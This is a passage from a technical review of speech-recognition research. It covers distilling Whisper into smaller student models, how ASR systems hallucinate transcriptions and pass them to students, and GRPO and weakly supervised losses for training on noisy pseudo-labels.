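| Student, no filter | 40.1% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| Student, gold filter | 35.3% | 66.9% | 61.1% |
| Student, second recognizer | 36.3% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
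| Student, matching of speech and text | 35.5% | 58.7% | 60.6% |

Both new filters worked about as well as the one that used gold transcripts, so the gains in Arabic don't depend on having gold transcripts for the training audio. Without any filter, the student still beat its teacher on two of the three groups, but it lost most of its advantage. A smaller student with half the encoder layers, trained on unfiltered labels, did worse than the teacher on all three groups.

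However, the filters bring in outside knowledge. SeamlessM4T was better than the teacher, with 32.3% on the benchmarks. Using the teacher's own confidence as the filter worked less well. It would rank a very bad transcript below a better one about 68% of the time, compared with 77% for matching speech to text and 82% for the second recognizer.

Small differences in WER between the filters mean little. In the first Arabic study, students trained with gold thresholds of 80%, 40%, 20% and 10% had WERs of 61.1%, 66.9%, 60.7% and 65.6% on the television dialects. This pattern has no obvious explanation, and random variation in training may account for several percentage points.

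### Is specialization the explanation?

Whisper large-v2 has to transcribe nearly a hundred languages, while the Arabic student models need to transcribe only one. Their gains could therefore come from devoting the whole network to Arabic and have little to do with correcting the teacher's errors.

Gandhi and colleagues' results in English offer some support. They also distilled Whisper medium.en, an English-only model. On test sets from the collections used in training, that student only matched its teacher's word error rate of 14.0%, whereas the student of the multilingual large-v2 beat its teacher by 1.1 points. But the two pairs also differ in size, and both students were trained on pseudo-labels from large-v2.

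Specializing in Arabic didn't help the students on every test set, although it should have. The best student was barely better than the teacher on FLEURS and Jordanian speech, and slightly worse on Palestinian speech. The student trained on unfiltered data was just as specialized, but it did worse than the teacher on all three and on Common Voice. It beat the teacher on average only because of its results on the Algerian and Moroccan recordings.

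Waheed and colleagues found the same pattern in other data. In the Casablanca collection of eight Arabic dialects, their student lost to the teacher on the three dialects the teacher transcribed best and beat it on the other five. On four Swahili test sets, the teacher's WER exceeded 100%, and a distilled student's was 42 to 143 points lower. On the two Swahili sets where the teacher's WER was about 50%, the student was 3 points better on one and 5 points worse on the other.

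Specialized full-size models aren't reliably better either. Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned large-v2 on gold transcripts from two Arabic collections, one of them broadcasts. WER on the broadcasts fell from 26.5% to 15.3%, but the average over all ten test sets rose from 55.1% to 67.7%. Zolkepli tested a version of large-v2 that other developers had fine-tuned for Malay. On Malaysian speech, its WER was 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for the original.

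The students mostly seem to have learned to avoid the teacher's worst failures. Waheed, Kadaoui and Abdul-Mageed counted the television transcripts with a character error rate above 75%. Whisper medium produced 635 of them, often with invented text or long repetitions, and one distilled student produced 108. Even the loosest filter removes such transcripts from the training data. Specialization may also have helped, because a student that has seen only Arabic targets is less likely to switch to another language. Using the same filter to distill the teacher into a student that keeps all its languages would separate the effect of filtering from that of specialization.

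### Stronger teachers are harder to beat

In *Fast Streaming Transducer ASR Prototyping via Knowledge Distillation with Whisper*, Thorbecke, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues (2024) varied the teacher while keeping the student the same. They trained 70-million-parameter transducers from scratch, one for each of six European languages. Whisper models of five sizes generated the labels for audio from Common Voice. The researchers used simple rules to remove labels with signs of hallucination, such as a word repeated three times or an implausible number of words per second.

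The table averages their results over the six languages.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's WER | Student's WER | Languages in which the student won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 million | 39.8% | 29.1% | 6 |
| 74 million | 29.0% | 21.9% | 6 |
| 244 million | 16.7% | 15.2% | 3 |
| 769 million | 11.4% | 12.9% | 2 |
| 1,550 million | 9.4% | 12.0% | 2 |

The teachers' figures come from OpenAI and an earlier release of Common Voice, and the last one must be for a model older than large-v3, which generated the labels. Differences of a point or two are therefore uncertain, but the trend is clear. The weakest teacher's students beat it by more than ten points but were still the worst of all the students. A developer who wants an accurate recognizer is better off with the best teacher available, even if the student will never match it.

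Recent student models mostly come close to strong teachers without beating them. *Compressing Streaming Neural Audio Encoders via Latent-Space Distillation* (2026) describes three small encoders trained to reproduce the vectors from larger ones. With the same decoder attached, their average WERs were 0.4% to 1.9% (relative) higher than their teachers'. They beat their teachers on a few test sets, perhaps because the teacher's vectors are a smoother target than transcripts.

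Distil-Whisper's successors have not clearly beaten their teacher either. Hugging Face's *Distil-Whisper* model card for distil-large-v3 puts it within one percentage point of large-v3's WER on long recordings, with both the fast and the slow method. The card for distil-large-v3.5, which trained on 98,000 hours, compares it with OpenAI's turbo model, a version of large-v3 with only four decoder layers. Hugging Face's *whisper large v3 turbo* card describes turbo's loss of quality as minor. On new datasets, distil-large-v3.5 has a lower WER than turbo on short clips (7.08% against 7.30%) but a higher one on long recordings (11.39% against 10.25%).

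According to Wolfram's *Whisper-V1 Multilingual Turbo*, OpenAI trained Turbo, the shortened model, for two more passes through the transcription data used to train large-v3, so Turbo isn't a student of large-v3 in the usual sense. In Zolkepli's tests, Turbo tied with large-v3 on clean English audiobooks (3.5% error) and Malaysian speech (31.8%) but was worse on noisy speech (36.1% against 34.5%).

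### What the winning students have in common

The students that clearly beat a larger teacher were trained on audio similar to the test recordings, had a teacher that often failed on those recordings, or both. In most cases, gold transcripts, a second recognizer or a few simple rules also helped the student avoid the teacher's worst labels.

Except for Thorbecke and colleagues' students, the students that most clearly beat their teachers also kept the teacher's encoder at full depth. When Gandhi and colleagues halved the encoder of their student with two decoder layers, its WER on familiar collections rose from 12.6% to 16.0%, and it no longer beat the teacher. In Arabic, halving the encoder of a student with 16 decoder layers raised the average WER from 48.2% to 53.2%, and restoring all 32 decoder layers lowered it only to 53.0%. The encoder is apparently hard to shrink without losing accuracy,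 even though much of the decoder can be removed.

Gandhi and colleagues found that every cut in the number of layers made the student less accurate, so being small was not in itself an advantage. A full-size copy of the teacher, trained further on the same filtered labels, might therefore have beaten both the teacher and the student, but neither they nor the researchers in the Arabic study report training one.

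## How do invented transcriptions arise and reach later models?

A speech recognizer sometimes writes a fluent sentence that nobody said. When developers use that recognizer as a teacher, the sentence can become a pseudo-label, and nothing in its wording shows that it is wrong.

### Mishearing, repetition and hallucination

Researchers call such text a hallucination. In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) define it as fluent and coherent output that is unrelated in meaning to the speech. A mishearing, by contrast, sounds like the original words, and in a repetition the recognizer gets stuck on a word or phrase. The recognizers they trained on audiobooks made all three errors:

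| Error | Speech | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch" | "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch" |
| Repetition | "indeed ah" | "a ay indeed ay ay ay" and so on |
| Hallucination | "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now" | "will you let annabel ask her if she sees what it is" and so on |

A reader can often guess the words behind a mishearing, and a loop is obviously a malfunction. But only someone who replays the recording will notice that the sentence about Annabel is invented. Word error rate (WER) doesn't reveal it either, because it counts an invented word the same as a misheard one.

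The boundaries are less clear in practice. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) counts loops as hallucinations. In an example from *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), one recognizer turned "probably i i had asthma" into "What about Erasmus?" A human reviewer labeled this a hallucination, although "Erasmus" sounds a little like "asthma". When pairs of reviewers classified 500 transcripts, most of them very inaccurate, they agreed on only 71%.

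### Frequency and harm

For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, which contains recordings of people with aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to find or form words. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these inventions were harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people, or implied a false authority. In one example, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added several sentences, including a claim that "he killed a number of people".

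Transcripts of speakers with longer stretches of silence contained more hallucinations. Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, so the average hallucination rate of 1% understates the problem for the people whose speech is most affected. Later in 2024, an Associated Press article in Fortune (2024) described the use of Whisper in hospitals. More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers had told its reporters that Whisper makes up text.

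Hallucinations are much more common when there is no speech. Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds, and it output words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" accounted for 25% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" for another 10%.

In a smaller test with 200 sounds, Whisper wrote text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips. Changing a sound's length usually changed the text as well, so Whisper doesn't simply associate each sound with a particular phrase.

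Non-speech sounds can also spoil the transcription of real speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. Loops or stock phrases appeared in 12% of the transcripts when the added sounds lasted ten seconds, and in 45% when they lasted thirty. The longer recordings also exceeded Whisper's 30-second segments, so it had to continue from one segment to the next.

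### Why published rates differ

Different papers report very different rates even for the same model and the same audio. Large-v3's rate on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city noise, ranges from 76% to almost 100%, depending on which outputs the researchers count:

- In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) count any output at all and report 99.97%.
- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, apply a rule from Whisper's own software. It discards the text if the model gives a probability above 60% that the segment contains no speech and also has low confidence in the words it wrote. This leaves a rate of 95–96%.
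- In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) discard the text whenever the no-speech probability is above 60%, however confident the model is in its words. They report 76.1%.

The gap between the last two figures shows that Whisper is often confident in text it has invented.

The measured rate also depends on whether punctuation counts as output. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background noise of an empty room. The model produced words for 61.9% of the clips, but it produced something, if only a full stop, for all of them. Barański and colleagues ignored outputs that were only punctuation, which partly explains why their rate is lower than most others.

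The choice of recordings has an even larger effect. Zolkepli searched several speech and sound collections for clips on which large-v3 got stuck repeating text or wrote words where a separate program detected no speech. He found such failures in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube excerpts, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but contains only segments cut to the speech. A researcher who tests only on collections like GigaSpeech could conclude that hallucination is rare.

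With difficult speech, the measured hallucination rate also depends on who or what classifies the errors. Atwany and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o mini compare transcripts with references. It found hallucinations in 0.3% of large-v3's transcripts for clean audiobooks, 4.5% for medical conversations, 15.4% for US Supreme Court recordings and 17.6% for air traffic control. These rates probably include many severe mishearings. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human reviewer on 60% of transcripts, but with Frieske and Shi's automatic method on only 10%. That method looks for fluent transcripts that have a high error rate and differ in meaning from the reference.

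Recognizers other than Whisper also invent transcriptions. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's model, tested newer recognizers on noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and Fun-ASR did so for 29.3%.

### What the decoder contributes

When the audio contains no speech, an encoder-decoder recognizer can still output text to which its decoder assigns a high probability. In Wang and colleagues' test on city noise, a CTC model, which has no such decoder, output text for only 13.5% of the clips. But its training data also differed from Whisper's, so the decoder may not explain the whole difference between the two models.

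Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of Whisper's decoder that were responsible. Each decoder layer has 20 attention heads, which determine what earlier information to use for the next token. Switching off three of the 20 in every layer reduced the rate from 99.97% to 24.1% but raised WER on clean audiobooks from 2.1% to 3.6%.

The encoder also contributes to hallucinations. Aparin and colleagues found that a simple classifier could partly predict from the encoder's output whether Whisper would hallucinate. By changing a few features of that output, they reduced large-v3's hallucination rate on a mix of non-speech sounds from 87% to 29%. English recognition became only slightly worse, but the character error rate on one Chinese test rose from 9% to 43%.

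### Mismatched transcripts

Training data could explain why Whisper favors certain phrases, which the decoder's design does not. Frieske and Shi tested the effect of training data in a controlled experiment. They trained a recognizer on 360 hours of audiobooks, about 104,000 recordings, with correct transcripts. They also trained four models of the same design on the same data plus 10,000 recordings with the wrong transcripts.

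| Added recordings | Added transcripts | WER, clean | WER, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.27% | 15.65% |
| A few, repeated | All different | 6.99% | 17.61% |
| All different | All different | 8.47% | 19.80% |
| Ten mismatched pairs, repeated | Ten mismatched pairs, repeated | 10.71% | 21.34% |
| All different | A few, repeated | 16.78% | 38.69% |

The same number of wrong transcripts did almost no harm on clean speech in one case but more than doubled the error rate in another. They did the most harm when the same text was paired with many unrelated recordings. Most errors from the model trained on those pairs were copies of the repeated text, even when the speech was clear. By Frieske and Shi's criteria, about 8% of its test transcripts were hallucinations, compared with 1–2% for the other models.

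A calculation suggests why repeated text is so harmful. Suppose that ten sentences account for all 10,000 wrong transcripts. Each then makes up about 0.9% of the training transcripts, and the model can memorize it completely. If the model gives each correct word in a new 20-word recording a probability of 90%, the correct transcript has a probability of about 12%, much higher than that of the memorized sentence. But if it gives each word only 75%, the probability of the correct transcript falls to 0.3%, and a search that compares whole transcripts may choose the memorized sentence. This would also explain why the error rate rose by more points on noisy recordings.

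When every recording and every wrong transcript was different, the damage was harder to see, because the model's WER on clean speech was only 1.2 points above the baseline. But when Frieske and Shi put a second of loud noise before each test recording, the model hallucinated more often, while the baseline hardly changed. The invented sentences were mostly new, with only an occasional name or term from the training transcripts. Mismatched data can therefore make a model more likely to hallucinate without teaching it to repeat a particular phrase.

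These results come from one small model design, apparently with one training run per data set. The slight improvement in the second row is probably due to chance, and other differences of that size may be too. The effect of repeated text is much too large to be due to chance.

### Did Whisper learn its phrases from captions?

Web captions probably contain many mismatches of the most harmful type. Thousands of videos end with different music or background noise, and their captions may all finish with the same thanks or the same credit to a subtitling group. Barański and colleagues found that Whisper transcribed non-speech sounds as several such phrases, including "subtitles by the amara org community", "hello everyone welcome to my channel" and the name of a transcriber.

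Whisper must have learned the subtitle credit from its training text, because people don't say it in conversation. But it accounts for only 0.46% of the hallucinations. The much more frequent "thank you" is also common in ordinary speech, so a decoder might fall back on it even if every training transcript were correct.

Aparin and colleagues attribute Whisper's hallucinations to silence, noise and music that were paired with unrelated text in its training data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and OpenAI hasn't released the data. Whisper's training set included silent segments, which should have helped prevent the problem, but wrongly timed captions could have counteracted them by placing text from elsewhere in a video over silence.

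Researchers could test the explanation with OLMoASR, whose developers published the identifiers of their audio and captions. They could count how often each stock phrase occurs in segments without speech, train one model with these segments and one without them, and compare how the two models transcribe noise.

### How hallucinations pass to students

Developers who leave a teacher's hallucinations in the pseudo-labels recreate the worst condition in Frieske and Shi's experiment. Whisper transcribes thousands of different noises as "thank you", so a student would be trained on a systematic error in which many unrelated recordings have the same wrong text.

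Developers try to filter out hallucinations before training. For its Granary collection, NVIDIA used lists of phrases that Whisper often invents. Zolkepli counted 3,028 such phrases in 23 languages. Filtering by phrase can also remove recordings in which someone really says "thank you for watching".

Zolkepli argues that filtering improves the labels but leaves the student with the teacher's weakness. The filter deletes the clips on which the teacher failed, so the student never trains on music or noise paired with the correct label, an empty transcript. Developers also tend to cut audio down to the speech before labeling it, which removes most of the silence. The student then has almost no examples that teach it to output nothing. Zolkepli thinks developers should correct the teacher instead.

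A student model may have few silent examples in its training data, but that doesn't mean it will inherit its teacher's hallucinations. If it starts from random weights and trains only on correct labels for speech, it might output the teacher's phrases, other text or nothing when given noise.

Other students, such as Distil-Whisper, start with some of their teacher's weights. A hallucination could pass to the student through these copied weights even if the filter removed every bad label.

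### Do students hallucinate like their teachers?

Zolkepli names Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper (a Japanese model), Canary and Parakeet as models trained on Whisper's labels, but he tested none of them. His benchmark covers Whisper large-v2, large-v3, the shortened turbo model and two versions of Whisper that other developers fine-tuned for Malay.

Large-v2 and large-v3 are a real teacher and student, because large-v2 labeled most of the audio used to train large-v3. The table shows how often each model produced words for audio without speech.

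| Audio | Clips | Teacher (large-v2) | Student (large-v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% |

The student hallucinated less than its teacher on all three types of audio, but it still hallucinated on most clips. The two models differed by ten clips on room tone, and some of the music may contain singing. When Zolkepli tested both models on recordings of commonly hallucinated phrases, the student recognized 69.8% of them and the teacher 63.6%, so the student's lower hallucination rates didn't come from producing less text in general.

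The comparison doesn't show where the student's remaining hallucinations came from. Large-v3 also trained on a million hours of web transcripts, so it could have learned the same phrases from captions even if large-v2's labels had contained none.

The evidence from Distil-Whisper is more favorable to filtering. On long recordings, the model inserted about a third fewer unspoken words than its teacher, large-v2. But inserted words include ordinary mistakes as well as hallucinations, and Distil-Whisper's shorter decoder and different training clips may have reduced them as much as the filter did.

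Atwany and colleagues compared the same two models more directly, using GPT-4o mini to identify hallucinations in samples of 1,000 recordings. The student had a lower hallucination rate than its teacher on six of 13 test sets, a higher rate on six and the same rate on one. Its rate was lower on meetings (11.2% against 15.8%) and celebrity interviews (7.2% against 11.2%), but higher on air traffic control (29.6% against 19.6%) and on recordings with noise designed to mislead recognizers (64.3% against 57.6%). Several of the other differences were one or two recordings in a thousand.

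Distillation therefore doesn't reliably pass on hallucinations or remove them, at least for recordings that contain speech. Zolkepli's argument is mainly about silence, music and noise, and none of these studies tested Distil-Whisper on such audio. A simple check would be to run Distil-Whisper on his benchmark.

NVIDIA's Canary fits the argument less well than Distil-Whisper does, as Zolkepli partly acknowledges. Sekoyan and colleagues took non-speech audio from recordings that the Granary filters had set aside, paired it with empty transcripts, and added it to Canary's training data. The filtering therefore provided the examples of silence that Zolkepli says students lack.

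### Remedies outside the model

Developers can also deal with hallucinations without changing the recognizer. They can use a voice activity detector, a separate program that finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, and give the recognizer only those parts. Barański and colleagues tested a detector called Silero on short recordings of speech with other sounds added before or after it.

| Treatment | WER |
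|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases from the output | 17.1% |
| Removing non-speech audio with Silero | 8.0% |
| Both | 6.5% |

Detectors can mistake noise for speech. Wang and colleagues report that a later version of Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds. Phrase lists can delete real speech, so Barański and colleagues left "thank you" off theirs, although it was the most common hallucination. A list may also help little with sounds from a different collection. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list from one sound collection, and it lowered the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K only from 76.1% to 75.4%.

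### Teaching a model to write nothing

A more lasting remedy is to train the recognizer on non-speech audio with empty transcripts. But a recognizer trained only on such audio can learn to produce empty transcripts for speech too. Wang and colleagues trained Whisper's whole decoder on 105 hours of noise and music. The hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but WER on audiobooks rose to 100%. When they trained only the three attention heads they had identified, the hallucination rate fell to 15.5%, and WER on clean audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

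One of the Malay models in Zolkepli's benchmark shows a milder form of the same problem. Its developers had fine-tuned turbo on a mixture of speech and non-speech audio, and the resulting model wrote words for 16.7% of the room-tone clips, compared with 59.5% for turbo. However, it recognized only 41.1% of the spoken stock phrases, compared with 68.0% for turbo, and it left out the speech entirely in 58.0% of the clips in a test of repeated words. Zolkepli blames the non-speech audio, but the phrases were in 83 languages, and fine-tuning for Malay had badly damaged the model's performance in most other languages, which probably explains some of the missed phrases.

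Zolkepli proposes teaching the model both when to write a phrase and when not to. He collected phrases that Whisper often hallucinates and synthesized 22,845 training clips in which a voice actually says them. He then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 ways, each once with these clips and once without. All the training sets also contained real speech, and non-speech audio paired with empty transcripts.

Adding the spoken phrases reduced hallucinations on real recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32. Hallucinations fell even though clips with empty transcripts made up only 47% of each model's 16,000 training clips, compared with 77% without the phrases.

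The table shows the model that Zolkepli considers the best, along with its counterpart trained without the spoken phrases.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Without spoken phrases | With spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words written for real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recognized | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| WER, clean audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Average CER, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

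On room tone, the best model's hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, or from 26 clips to one. But it still wrote words for almost half of the real recordings without speech, and it became less accurate in other languages. Adding the spoken phrases also increased hallucinations in this pair of models and one other. The best model's advantage is that it hallucinated less than the original while recognizing more of the phrases. Its counterpart without the added phrases hallucinated even less but missed half of them.

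The stock phrases themselves may not have caused the difference, because the clips also added more speech in many languages, and the phrase test used synthetic voices from the same process as the training clips. Training a third set of models with the same amount of other synthetic speech would show whether the choice of phrases matters.

Zolkepli also disagrees with Wang and colleagues about which parts of the network need to change. In Zolkepli's experiments, adjusting only the attention components hardly reduced hallucinations. Adjusting the feed-forward layers as well, which process each position separately, lowered the rate in all 15 comparisons that included the spoken phrases. Wang and colleagues got a large reduction by adjusting only three attention heads, but they trained only on non-speech audio and tested on short clips of city noise.

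Zolkepli corrected a teacher model but didn't train a student on its labels. The corrected teacher should produce fewer invented pseudo-labels, but a student trained only on speech might still need examples of silence in its own training data.

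## What stops a student from copying its teacher's errors?

Filters can remove repetition loops and invented sentences from the training data, but a plausible wrong word usually gets through, and ordinary training then treats it like any other word. Kumar and colleagues left such words in the pseudo-labels but used the pseudo-labels only to score transcripts that the student generated itself.

### Scoring instead of copying

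The scoring method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which AI developers created to train language models on reasoning problems. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025) had already applied it to recognizers, with human transcripts as the reference. In Kumar and colleagues' version, each recording goes through four steps:

1. The student writes four transcripts, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the transcripts usually differ.
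2. Software compares each transcript with the pseudo-label and gives it a reward of 1 minus its word error rate (WER).
3. It subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the transcript's advantage.
4. Training makes the tokens of transcripts with a positive advantage more probable and those of transcripts with a negative advantage less probable.

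For a transcript with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model keep training stable.

Suppose a speaker says "the last ferry to the island leaves at nine tonight", and the pseudo-label has "fairy" instead of "ferry". The student might write these four transcripts:

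| Student's transcript | Errors against the pseudo-label | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| the last ferry to the island leaves at nine tonight | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| the last ferry to the island leaves at night tonight | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| the last ferry to island leaves at nine tonight | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| the lost ferry to the island leaves at night tonight | 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

All four transcripts lose 0.1 for writing "ferry". If the label were correct, every reward and the average would be 0.1 higher, so the last column would stay the same. The label's error therefore has no effect on this update, while the rest of the label still trains the student to prefer "nine" to "night".

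The penalty no longer cancels if one of the transcripts contains "fairy". If the second transcript had matched the pseudo-label exactly, its reward would be 1.0 and the average 0.85. It would score 0.15 above average and the correct transcript only 0.05 above, so training would favor the error.

How strongly each method teaches the error depends on p, the probability the student already gives to "fairy". If the only alternative is "ferry", cross-entropy raises the network's score for "fairy" in proportion to 1 − p. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation raises it, on average, in proportion to p(1 − p). The extra factor of p makes GRPO's effect a hundredth as strong at p = 0.01 and half as strong at p = 0.5.

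The push never becomes negative, so GRPO doesn't make the model unlearn an error that the label repeats. Kumar and colleagues call the mechanism "self-limiting rather than self-correcting". They trained for five passes through the data, and the model might pick up more errors in a much longer run.

### Results on bank calls

Kumar and colleagues trained the same student on about 54 hours of bank calls, with labels from seven teachers and with gold transcripts.

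| Source of the labels | WER of the labels | Student, ordinary fine-tuning | Student, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.42% | 32.11% | 14.06% |
| Whisper Small | 17.23% | 20.23% | 12.71% |
| Whisper Medium | 16.61% | 18.11% | 12.58% |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.61% | 17.21% | 12.17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 12.46% | 14.34% | 11.81% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 12.44% | 14.96% | 11.83% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 11.05% | 13.83% | 11.35% |
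| Gold transcripts | – | 10.27% | 10.78% |

The student always had a higher WER than its labels after ordinary fine-tuning, but after GRPO it had a lower WER than the labels from every teacher except Qwen3-ASR. The difference was 12.4 percentage points with Whisper Tiny and 2.4 with Large-V3. GRPO's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also shrank, from 18.1 points with Tiny to 2.5 with Qwen3-ASR, and ordinary fine-tuning was slightly better with gold transcripts.

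Because the error rates of the labels and the students come from different calls, the 0.3-point difference for Qwen3-ASR means little, and any performance gap recovered (PGR) is approximate. For Tiny, with the gold-trained student's 10.27% as the ceiling, it is

(26.42 − 14.06) / (26.42 − 10.27) = 0.77.

The student that trained on the same labels in the ordinary way has a PGR of −0.35. For Large-V3, GRPO's PGR is 0.56.

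GRPO made the choice of teacher much less important. Across the four Whisper teachers, each additional point of label WER raised the student's WER by 1.31 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.16 with GRPO. Tiny's labels with GRPO gave a better student than Large-V3's labels without it. But ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-ASR's labels did slightly better than either, so a developer with access to a stronger teacher can get a similar benefit by switching to it.

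About three quarters of the improvement with Tiny's labels came from inserting fewer words. Insertions fell from 15.2 to 1.9 per 100 reference words, while omissions rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.7. GRPO penalizes a transcript for every extra word, so it teaches a student when to stop writing as well as which words to choose.

### How many errors did the students copy?

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether individual wrong words in the training labels reappeared in the student's output. After ordinary fine-tuning, the student reproduced nearly 100% of them, however accurate the rest of the label was. After GRPO, it reproduced 68% of the wrong words in labels with a single error and 27% of those in labels with 11 or more. Because the student was trained on these same labels, a good deal of the copying after ordinary fine-tuning is probably memorization.

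They attribute the drop from 68% to 27% to the number of errors in the label, since a sampled transcript has to make all of the same mistakes to match it. The kind of error may matter too. When a teacher gets only one word wrong, that word is often hard for any recognizer, so the student may miss it in the same way without having learned the error from the teacher. Labels with 11 errors are more likely to contain nonsense that the student would never produce.

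Before GRPO, a given wrong word appeared in 10–30% of the student's sampled transcripts. If the samples were independent, 34–76% of the groups of four would contain it. Many errors must therefore have received some reinforcement, which is consistent with GRPO reducing copying but not coming close to ending it.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the wrong words appeared in more than 95% of the samples. The common recipe of fine-tuning a model first and then applying GRPO therefore works poorly. With Tiny's labels, it gave a WER of 22.77%, compared with 14.06% for GRPO alone. The samples had become so alike that the standard deviation of their rewards fell from 0.06–0.09 to about 0.01, which left GRPO little basis for favoring one sample over another.

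Fine-tuning first does help when the text is accurate, and it gave the best result on gold transcripts, at 9.49%. In an earlier paper, *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), the same group had a speech synthesizer read the correct transcripts of the bank calls aloud, trained the same student on these recordings, and tested it on the same real calls. WER was 36.71% with fine-tuning alone, 22.09% with GRPO alone and 20.21% with both in sequence.

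The synthetic recordings had perfect transcripts, so GRPO's advantage there can't come from ignoring wrong words. As with Tiny's labels, much of the gain came from fewer insertions. GRPO seems to help whenever the audio and text match poorly, whether the problem is in the audio or the text. Training on real calls with Tiny's faulty labels also produced a much better student than training on synthetic speech with correct transcripts.

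### When the samples contain nothing to choose from

GRPO can only reinforce outputs the student already produces. Kumar and colleagues tried to adapt their English-trained student to Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese and Serbian, but it wrote the sounds in English-like spelling. Every sample had a WER above 100%, and the scores no longer separated better transcripts from worse ones. After the student was fine-tuned to learn each script, GRPO lowered the character error rate (CER) in all four languages, for example from 58.8% to 49.9% in Vietnamese. The results were still poor because each language had less than six hours of training audio.

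In *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages*, Hu, Ouma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on existing transcripts in 51 African languages. They then selected 15,285 clips for which the best of ten samples was much better than a typical one. The model got no training signal from recordings that it always transcribed perfectly, or from those on which every attempt was equally bad.

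On very noisy test recordings, GRPO on these selected clips lowered WER from 42.8% to 42.0%, compared with 42.2% for GRPO on randomly chosen clips. The drop to 42.0% came mainly from about 1% of the test recordings, on which the fine-tuned model had been getting stuck in loops. Additional training on the selected clips doesn't by itself explain the gain, because one more pass of ordinary training on them raised WER to 47.9%.

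### A warning from mathematics

GRPO with wrong references worked less well in experiments with language models. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were all wrong. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than when they trained it on correct answers, and no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in the required format. They also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right in earlier studies that had reported little harm from wrong answers.

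Their result fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation in one respect. The wrong answers came from the model they then trained, so it was likely to produce them again, and GRPO rewarded it for doing so. The reward also depended only on the final answer, whereas a transcript with a wrong word still contains many correct ones that can guide training.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with it. Training with random numbers as reference answers made the model worse than it was before, even though it would seldom produce those numbers. Dividing by the standard deviation may be the cause, because it gives a large advantage to a single lucky match in a group of failures. In speech recognition, lucky matches should matter less because of the correct words in the label.

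Kumar and colleagues plan to combine GRPO with repeated self-training, in which each round's student labels the data for the next. The labels would then contain exactly the errors that the student tends to make, and fewer of the penalties would cancel.

### Letting the loss skip a word

A developer can also keep the transcript as the target but train the model in a way that allows for errors in it. Bataev did this for missing words in LibriSpeech transcripts. The Weakly Supervised Transducer (Gao, Liao and colleagues, *WST*, 2025) handles wrong and extra words as well as missing ones.

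An ordinary transducer's loss adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the transcript with the audio, each of which has to include every token in the transcript. The new loss adds two kinds of detour. One skips a token in the transcript, and the other passes over some audio for which the transcript has no text. Both use a wildcard symbol and carry a fixed penalty. The wildcard's probability is the average over all tokens except the blank:

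P(wildcard) = (1 − P(blank)) / (number of tokens − 1).

With a vocabulary of 200 tokens, if the network gives the blank a probability of 10% and the token "fairy" 0.01%, the wildcard has about 0.45%. Unless the penalty is large, the detour dominates the sum, and training hardly pushes the network towards "fairy". If the network instead gives "fairy" 30%, the detour contributes almost nothing, and training pushes the network towards the mistaken word at full strength. At the start of training, all tokens are about equally probable, so the penalty makes the network follow the transcript until it has learned enough to give the transcript's wrong tokens a low probability.

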